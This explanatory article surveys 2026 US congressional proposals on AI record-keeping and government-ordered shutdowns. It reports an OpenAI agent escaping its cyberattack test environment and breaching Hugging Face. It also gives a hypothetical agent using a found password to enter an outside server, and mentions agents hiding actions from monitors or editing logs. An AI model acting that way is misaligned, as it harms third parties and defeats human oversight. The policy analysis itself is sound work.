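# Proposals in the US Congress to Require Records of AI Behaviour and Allow Government-Ordered Shutdowns

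## What the proposals are and what prompted them

In 2026, members of the United States Congress put forward proposals to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two measures recur in them. The first would require AI companies to keep records of what their systems do, so that investigators can work out how a dangerous event came about. The second would allow the federal government to order a company to restrict, slow or shut down a system.

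No single bill appears to provide in full for both record-keeping and government-ordered shutdowns. The best-known proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a detailed shutdown power but very little on records. A company would have to preserve a model's weights and telemetry (the data a system sends back about its own operation) only after receiving an order. The Stop Rogue AI Act has the opposite emphasis. WLRN's mid-September overview, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, describes it as a plan for federal guidelines on tracking AI agents and monitoring their actions, not as a shutdown bill.

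### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and each bill sets its own threshold, based on either the amount of computation used to train the model or the cost of that computation. Training produces the model's *weights*, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

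*Inference* is running a trained model to get output from it. A company that offers a model over the internet usually keeps the weights on machines it controls or rents, so it can stop inference there. Any kill switch would be hard to apply to *open-weight* models, because their developers let anyone download the weights and run them on machines the developers don't control.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. An agent can do damage itself, possibly before anyone has checked what it is doing, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

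*Logging* means recording, as it happens, what an AI system was asked, what it produced and what actions it took. Suppose an agent assigned to fix some software finds a password in a file and uses it to enter another company's server. A good log would include the instruction, the file and the login, in order. *Record preservation* is a weaker duty. A company must keep the records that exist when an incident occurs or an order arrives, but if nobody recorded the login, there is no record of it to keep. *Incident reporting* means the company tells the government that something went wrong and gives its own account of it. Most of the proposals include incident reporting, which is one reason people mistake them for laws that require logging.

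*Red-teaming* means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave or break its safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act defines it as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. The definition matters because the event that brought these bills to public attention began during a test.

### The Hugging Face incident

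In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the evaluation prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The models were supposed to attack only inside the test, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models. Early reports described a single agent, which Roll Call said was a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released. By September WLRN was referring to more than one agent.

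OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. On 23 July, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

The Hugging Face breach did not prompt the text of the bill. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) points out that the draft the sponsors posted is dated 13 July, three days before the breach became public. Despite the article's title, the bill was formally introduced after the disclosure. The sponsors then cited the breach in their announcement as an example of the risk they had in mind, though it is an imperfect example because it started in a structured test and the bill excludes events inside such tests.

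Two other House proposals also began in June. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran had already introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act late that month, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors had published on 4 June. The incident gave the sponsors of all these proposals a concrete case to argue from. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, told Nextgov/FCW that the incident could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. Some later proposals started from the incident. Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, for example, cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September.

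In June, the government had already in effect shut down two frontier models under existing law, using a trade power that was not written for that purpose. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both made by the AI company Anthropic, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so, as Roll Call reports, it cut off everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the cut-off to 12 June and the return of access to 1 July.

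That power does not ensure that a company can stop a model it no longer controls. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the AI Kill Switch Act, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut a system down when it malfunctions or causes serious harm.

### Bills, outlines and drafts

These proposals differ considerably in legal standing, though news reports often call them all "bills". A proposal formally becomes a bill when a member of Congress introduces it. In the House, it then gets a number beginning with "H.R." and goes to one or more committees. To advance a bill, a committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. Most bills never get that far. Those that do still need a majority vote in the House, and the Senate has to pass the same text. The president can then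 sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 July lists the two main House bills. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, went to the Committee on Homeland Security. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, came from Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with Trahan and four others. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

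The entry also confirms that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, incorrectly dates the introduction to June. In June, he and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader text that Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) correctly calls a discussion draft. FedScoop explains that a discussion draft is a bill circulated for comment that nobody has yet formally introduced. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the press release of 23 July, says that the sponsors developed the FRONTIER Act as part of that wider framework.

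H.R. 9917 and H.R. 9925 would both let a cabinet secretary act against a model, but on different grounds. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power over a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the Secretary might be able to act before anything has gone wrong. It also has much more extensive provisions for audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports.

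The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which is less definite than a discussion draft because it describes a bill without supplying the legal text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models among the plan's provisions. Rep. Don Beyer, one of the three authors, said that they were still seeking advice on the legislative text. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a different SAFE AI Act in July. Under his proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, would lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's summary.

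The Senate draft is the hardest of the proposals to describe with certainty, because what is publicly known about it comes largely from unnamed people. Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota and Ted Cruz of Texas, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been revising an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist for its account of a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold,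 2026) reported that the bill might be introduced as early as the following week. More than a month later, The News International still described the text as something the senators had drafted. Any of its terms may have changed since.

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), another law firm's note, describes the draft as early and private. The draft has no standing in Congress until a member introduces it, and Anthropic is one of the companies that such a law would regulate.

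The table sets the proposals side by side. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Type | Sponsors or authors | Date | Core power | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced House bill; Nextgov/FCW gives no number | Moran (R-Texas) | Late June 2026 | Developers must report safety incidents | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Introduced House bill | Lieu (D-Calif.), Moran (R-Texas) | 23 July 2026 | Companies must be able to shut systems down; Homeland Security can order it after a covered incident | In the Homeland Security Committee, late November |
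| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced House bill | Obernolte (R-Calif.), Trahan (D-Mass.) and others | 23 July 2026 | Audits and incident reports; Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Sent to two committees; Trahan reworking the text in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced bill, no number | Gottheimer (D-N.J.), Lawler (R-N.Y.) | 9 September 2026 | NIST guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling AI agents | Awaiting introduction, mid-September |
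| Senate draft | Draft under negotiation, no number | Thune (R-S.D.), Cruz (R-Texas), Klobuchar (D-Minn.) | In the press from September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Still a draft, mid-October |
| Anthropic's draft | Company draft, no number | Anthropic | Confirmed 16 October 2026 | Commerce can ask a federal judge to halt a model | Private draft, early November |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, no number | Jacobs (D-Calif.), Maloy (R-Utah), Beyer (D-Va.) | 19 November 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority | Bill text still to come |

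The FRONTIER Act may soon change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan published a section-by-section summary of her version on 19 November, but not the bill text. H.R. 9925 as introduced remains the formal bill until that text appears.

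The bills also face a deadline, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce a bill in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and has to start over in committee. On 9 November, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new members.

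## Deciding which companies and systems are covered

The AI Kill Switch Act would impose duties on few companies, because it would apply only to those that meet both a cost test and a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act instead starts with the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and would cover some companies that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

### The two tests in the AI Kill Switch Act

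Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill, an AI system meets the cost test for a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US price of cloud computing (computers that customers rent over the internet). The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that price. The test does not depend on what the developer actually paid, so a model that a company trained on its own chips for $70 million would still meet it if renting the same computing power would have cost $110 million.

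The revenue test concerns the company. It is one of three conditions that a "covered entity" has to meet:

- The company operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to third parties through a programmatic interface (a connection that lets other software use the model), a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

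A company does not have to train a model to be covered, so the bill could apply to a cloud company that hosts someone else's model or a software company whose product runs on one. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that this makes the bill broader than the state bills that have passed. She still read it as aimed at model developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. An ordinary business that uses ChatGPT would be very unlikely to reach the revenue threshold, which she called "very, very high".

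Because the bill uses the previous year's revenue, a company that began selling a powerful model in January and earned $3 billion by December would have no duties until the following January.

The bill's one express exemption covers companies that operate the technology, or make it available to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A university that gives researchers free access would be exempt, but a company that gives consumers free access and charges businesses would not. The bill has no separate exemption for small businesses or open-weight developers.

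The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, the capabilities of the systems, and how developers make the weights available. The commercial thresholds could therefore rise or fall, but the exemption for non-commercial use would stay.

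### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to the companies that train models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other substantial modification. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable rule on which stages of development count towards its $100 million threshold.

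Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". The bill also sets two higher tiers based on money, totalled across a company's affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Public report with each new model; reports of serious incidents |
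| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

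The June discussion draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, Roll Call (2026) reported. The sponsors then cut that figure to $50 million and added the spending requirement. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so an investment firm that trained a frontier model for its own trading could count as a large developer.

The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power would apply to any frontier developer, regardless of tier, and would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

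The SAFE AI Act has no published threshold. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs referred to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" when it announced the outline, but gave no figure for computation, cost or revenue.

### Converting dollars into operations

The two bills measure roughly the same thing in different units, and a conversion shows which threshold is lower. The example below uses Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI models, and rests on three assumptions:

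- Renting one H100 costs $2.50 an hour. This is an illustrative price, not a market quotation.
- The chip's top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is right for the 16-bit numbers common in training.
- The developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice. Engineers call this share *utilisation*, and the rest goes on delays such as waiting for data.

At $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or 1.44 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At 40% utilisation, a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

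On these assumptions, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold is a little over half of the FRONTIER Act's, and a model that just reached 10²⁶ operations would cost about $174 million to train. But with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 can process about twice as fast, the same $100 million would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, making the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold the higher of the two.

Falling prices raise the dollar threshold in the same way. With everything else fixed, the number of operations that $100 million buys is 1.44 × 10²⁶ divided by the hourly price:

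| Price per H100-hour | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|
| $4.00 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.50 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.00 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $1.44 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

A newer chip that does more work per dollar has the same effect as a price cut.

A fall in computing prices could release a model from the law even if the model didn't change. If the price fell from $2.50 to $2.00 an hour, the cost of 7 × 10²⁵ operations would fall from about $122 million to about $97 million, which is below the $100 million threshold. The bill does not specify whether the Secretary should use the price at the time of training or the current price. Using the price at the time of training would keep old models covered, but each new generation could still use more computation before reaching $100 million. The Secretary could correct for this in the yearly update, though the bill does not require it.

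### What each measure catches and misses

The major weakness of training cost and operation counts is that they measure what went into a model rather than what it can do. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below either threshold. Their advantage is that developers can estimate both before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

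The tests can also give different results. A developer that uses chips inefficiently reaches $100 million in costs after fewer operations than an efficient one. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised system for designing proteins would fall outside it at any size, while the cost test is not limited to general-purpose models.

Counting operations is the more common approach. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also use 10²⁶ operations in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar use 10²⁵ in their companion bills, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

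Revenue roughly indicates how many people rely on a system and whether its operator can afford to comply. It is a poor measure of danger, because a model can break into a computer network before its developer has sold anything.

Letting an agency designate the companies and systems covered is the most flexible approach, because officials can look at what a system does. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which companies and models the AI Kill Switch Act covers, including models that could advance AI capabilities in national security. CISA could in principle add a cheap model with exceptional hacking ability. But it could also raise the thresholds under industry pressure, and companies would have to plan around rules that might change every year.

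The FRONTIER Act gives officials much less freedom. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise the thresholds for operations, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This protects smaller developers from a gradual expansion of the law, but it fits badly with the bill's criteria, under which the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the operations threshold, but only Congress could do that. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is also restrictive, since the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it.

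### Three invented companies

Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar have each trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing for each model would cost about $347 million, so all three models meet the cost test and their developers are frontier developers. The companies use their models differently.

| Company | Business | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
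|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Sells access to a closed model; earned $2 billion from it last year; spent $4 billion on AI development in 36 months | Covered | Large frontier developer |
| Birch | Gives away the weights for others to run; earned $30 million in 36 months from support contracts; spent $1.2 billion | Not covered | Frontier developer, lowest tier |
| Cedar | Uses its model only for its own research; has no revenue; spent $4 billion in 36 months | Not covered | Frontier developer, lowest tier |

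The AI Kill Switch Act was written for companies like Alder, which runs the model on machines it controls, sells access to it and earns far more than $500 million.

Birch fails the revenue test. It probably also fails the condition on how it offers the model, because customers download the model and run it themselves, whereas a provider offering a programmatic interface or hosted service runs it for them. The law could still apply to a company that hosts Birch's model. A cloud provider that earned $600 million from the model would be a covered entity and would have to be able to stop the copies on its own machines. If ten providers each earned $100 million a year from it, the law would cover none of them, even though their combined revenue from the model would be $1 billion a year.

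The sponsors anticipated open weights to some extent, since the bill requires the Secretary to consider how developers make weights available. But it doesn't specify whether releasing weights should bring a developer under the law or keep it out. Covering Birch would also achieve less than covering Alder, because Birch can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

The FRONTIER Act deals with Birch more directly. It defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open-weight release well. Birch would have to publish a report when it released the model and report any serious incidents. Although it spends more than $1 billion, its revenue is below $50 million, so it would be exempt from the audit and safety framework requirements.

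Cedar is the hardest case for both bills. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't cover it because it has neither customers nor revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its internal use of the model. But only companies in the large tier must file regular reports on risks from internal use, so a company that uses its model only internally would not have to file them unless it had revenue from something else.

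The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* argues that the June draft's revenue threshold exempts big companies with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's AI company. Lowering the threshold to $50 million did not close this gap, because a company must still meet both the revenue test and the spending test to be covered. Anthropic's June policy framework would close it by requiring only one test. According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover developers of very large models with either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. Cedar, which spends about $1.3 billion a year, would be covered, but Birch, which spends about $400 million, would not.

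It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers an unreleased model at a company that already sells other models. Broadband Breakfast reads the Act as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach. The text also allows a broader reading, because a covered entity must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost. OpenAI could therefore qualify as a covered entity through the models it sells and owe the same duty for an expensive unreleased model. The sponsors could settle the question by adding one sentence. Cedar would remain outside the law even on the broader reading.

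### Small firms and dangerous systems

Supporters of high thresholds want to spare small firms the cost of compliance. That concern is reasonable, and Bhargava expects the shutdown features to be costly and burdensome to build. Anadolu Agency says the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only "some of the most powerful and commercially significant AI systems".

For developers, however, the cost test already excludes most small firms. A company that has used $100 million worth of computing power is not small in the ordinary sense, even if it has few employees. Adding a revenue test mainly exempts well-funded developers that have not started selling their models or that give them away.

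The revenue test is much more useful for companies that build on other people's models. The AI Kill Switch Act covers operators of any system that incorporates a covered technology, so without a revenue threshold it could reach thousands of software companies that sell products built on a frontier model. Most of them could not stop the underlying model, and Bhargava points out that the model's developer needs to build the shutdown function.

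The two claims are compatible because they concern different companies. A high revenue threshold protects small firms that use frontier models, but it also exempts some developers of potentially dangerous ones. The AI Kill Switch Act could avoid exempting those developers by applying the revenue test only to companies that didn't train the model themselves. To cover Cedar, the bill would also have to drop the condition that a developer must offer its model to third parties. The same changes would cover Birch, unless it limited its model to non-commercial use.

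## Recording what AI systems do

Neither of the main House bills would require a company to log what its AI systems do. The AI Kill Switch Act imposes only a preservation duty, and the FRONTIER Act requires larger developers to keep their audit documents. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to a logging rule. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would have NIST write standards that cover "tamper-proof logs" of agents' actions, but these would be voluntary for most organisations. Public accounts of the Senate proposals mention no express logging duty either.

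### What each proposal requires

| Proposal | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | "Preserve the model weights and telemetry" | Preservation after an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act | "retain an unredacted copy" | Retention of audit and assessment papers |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | "tamper-proof logs" (Axios' description) | Standards, voluntary for most organisations |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | "proposals for automated and continuous monitoring" | A plan for future oversight |
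| SAFE AI Act | No bill text yet | The announcement mentions no logging duty |
| Senate draft | No public text | Press accounts mention no logging duty |

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act describe its record-keeping more broadly than the bill's wording supports. Ted Lieu's office says in a summary that the bill would "preserve forensic records so we actually learn from failures", and Nextgov/FCW also refers to forensic records. The House text would require a company to preserve only weights and telemetry, "as soon as practicable" after an order.

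The bill doesn't define telemetry. Engineers often use the word for measurements such as error counts, response times and the number of requests from each account. Those figures might show that one customer's use jumped at 3 a.m., but not what the model wrote or did. A company could keep the figures, let the transcripts expire and argue that it had complied.

The duty to preserve records also starts late. Suppose a company automatically deletes its agents' transcripts after 14 days. An agent does serious damage on 1 March, the company finds out on 10 March, and it reports the incident on 24 March, within the bill's deadline. If the Secretary of Homeland Security issues an order on 25 March, the transcripts from 1 March will have been gone for ten days, and the company will not have broken the preservation rule. The transcripts would have been saved if the duty had started when the company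 learned of the incident. The bill doesn't set how long the company must keep what it preserves.

The Secretary could subpoena other documents, but only those that still exist. Covered companies would have a practical reason to keep some logs, because they must be able to suspend any "use pattern" that they or the Secretary identify as a risk, and identifying a pattern requires records of use. The companies would still decide what to record and when to delete it.

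The FRONTIER Act sets specific retention periods for audit and assessment reports, but not for logs. Under the House text, a large frontier developer must keep each yearly audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. Very large developers and their outside verifiers must keep assessment reports and "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. Agent logs that a verifier relied on would presumably count as supporting materials, but the bill would not require anyone to keep logs that the verifier never examined.

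Auditors and verifiers would have a right to see a developer's records, but that right wouldn't require the developer to create any. The bill's emergency section doesn't require companies to preserve records, so a company that had to suspend a model could delete its transcripts unless another law prevented it.

Officials could still require logging by regulation under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must explain how a developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A regulation could require that explanation to cover logging. Large developers would then have to follow the regulation or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. An emergency order can also depend on "specified safeguards" being in place, so the Secretary of Commerce could let a developer keep using a model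 only while the developer logged the model's actions.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organisations that run agents, including ordinary businesses and federal agencies. Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists what NIST's guidance would help them do:

- Keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems.
- Verify who built and who operates each agent.
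- Monitor agents in real time for data theft or for behaviour outside approved limits.
- Allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Logs appear only in Axios' account, not in the press release. Real-time monitoring differs from logging. A monitor can raise an alarm when an agent starts to copy a customer database, but if the organisation then discards the data, nobody can work out a month later what the agent had been doing before the alarm.

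Verification would rely on "verifiable identity and provenance", a phrase from the release, rather than on vendors' claims. Infoblox, a network-security company that supports the bill, wants standards based on the domain name system, the internet's address directory. For example, an agent might present a digital credential to a network, which could look up whether the named builder had issued it. An agent that broke in from outside would probably have no valid credential, so the network could treat it as unknown but would not learn who was running it.

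The two accounts also differ on how binding the standards would be. Axios reports the bill would push contractors bidding for new federal deals to meet them, while the sponsors' release says it requires contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, so contractors would have no standards to follow at first.

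Other proposals are further from requiring logs. A separate Senate bill from Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, Axios reports. The monitoring language in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is part of a list of what a later plan must contain, according to an unofficial copy on Congress.wiki. The SAFE AI Act is meant to bring "increased transparency", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The Senate draft's duty of care would benefit companies that could document their precautions, but it would not require them to keep logs.

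### What a useful agent log contains

TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) advises businesses to keep audit logs of prompts, model actions, API calls (requests that one program sends to another) and anything else needed to reconstruct an incident. An agent's most important log entries are usually its *tool calls*, which are its requests to other software to run a command, open a file or visit a website.

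The table shows a possible log entry for the agent described earlier, which was told to fix some software and used a password it had found to enter another company's server.

| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07 UTC | Puts events on different machines in order |
| Model version | Release 5.2, build 118 | Identifies the weights to test |
| Instruction | "Fix the failing login test" | Shows whether anyone asked for the action |
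| Output | A message that the agent will try the password | Shows what the agent wrote before acting |
| Tool call | Log in to an outside server | Shows what the agent did |
| Permissions | One code folder, no outside servers | Shows whether it exceeded its authority |
| Result | Login accepted | Separates an attempt from a success |
| Control of the log | Separate logging service; the agent can't edit entries | Shows how far to trust the rest |

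Besides the user's instructions, an agent reads web pages, documents and messages from other agents, any of which can contain text that redirects it. When someone plants such text deliberately, engineers call it *prompt injection*. If a log omits what the agent read, an outsider's attack could look like the agent's own decision.

Investigators also need the weights, which the AI Kill Switch Act would preserve. With the weights, they can put the same model in a similar situation a thousand times and count how often it repeats the action. Only the log can show what happened on 3 March, because ordinary use of a model doesn't change its weights.

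### The European Union's logging rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" systems even if nothing has gone wrong. This legal category is based mainly on what a system is used for, and includes systems for screening job applicants, assessing credit and some kinds of police work.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market | Build in "automatic recording of events" over the system's lifetime |
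| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires logs only of events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and that help providers and deployers to monitor it in use. The article gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Under Articles 19 and 26, other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month period for keeping logs.

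Splitting the record-keeping duty between providers and deployers suits AI agents, because usually neither has the whole record. The company that hosts the model can see that an agent asked to run a command, but the record of what the command did is on the customer's computer. A US rule that covered only the developers of frontier models would leave out the customer's records.

The EU law's scope would suit the American bills less well. The law classes a modest program that ranks job applicants as high-risk but may not class a far more capable coding agent that way. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's July evaluation. The logging duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated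 products, to 2 August 2028.

### How much to keep and who can read it

Storing the text that agents produce is cheap. Anthropic reported 30,000 agents in September 2026. If each agent added 2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to its log every day, the total would be 60 billion tokens a day. At about four bytes per token as plain text, that is about 240 gigabytes a day. The table uses an illustrative storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

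| Retention period | Text held | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.4 terabytes | About $70 |
| Six months (the EU minimum) | 44 terabytes | About $880 |
| Five years | 438 terabytes | About $8,800 |

A badly designed log could cost much more, because many agents process their whole history again at every step and the log might save all of it each time. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, a log of only the new text holds 100,000 tokens, while a log of the full input at every step holds about 5 million, roughly fifty times as many. Images and screen recordings would add more. Even so, a company that meets the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue could afford such a log.

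People could read only a tiny part of such a log. At three-quarters of a word per token, 60 billion tokens are 45 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 120,000 words, so the company would need 375,000 people to read each day's output. Reading one transcript in a thousand would still take 375 people.

Companies therefore have to use software, often another AI model, to pick out the transcripts that people should see. If that model cost $0.50 per million tokens, screening everything would cost $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year, far more than storing the logs. If a law required only storage, a company could keep complete logs and still not notice a problem recorded in them.

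A sensible rule would set different retention periods for different parts of the log. Companies could keep the full text for about six months and a shorter list of tool calls, permissions and results for several years. They would need to suspend all deletion as soon as they suspected an incident. If harm was discovered after the full text had been deleted, the shorter list would at least show which systems each agent had accessed.

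Access could also depend on its purpose. A company's security staff need to search its logs every day, but an outside auditor may need only a sample, and a government investigator only the records of one incident. The FRONTIER Act allows a large developer to require its yearly auditor to work on its premises and to restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to test the logs with its own software, which is the only practical way to examine 240 gigabytes a day.

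### Preventing tampering

A separate program with its own permissions has to write the log of an agent's actions, so that the agent can't edit it. The AI Kill Switch Act counts concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism as a covered incident, so an agent that altered its log outside a test could trigger the government's emergency power if officials noticed the alteration.

A company may also have reasons to change a log, especially when penalties run to millions of dollars a day. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The logging program calculates each new fingerprint from the latest entry and the previous fingerprint:

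*fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

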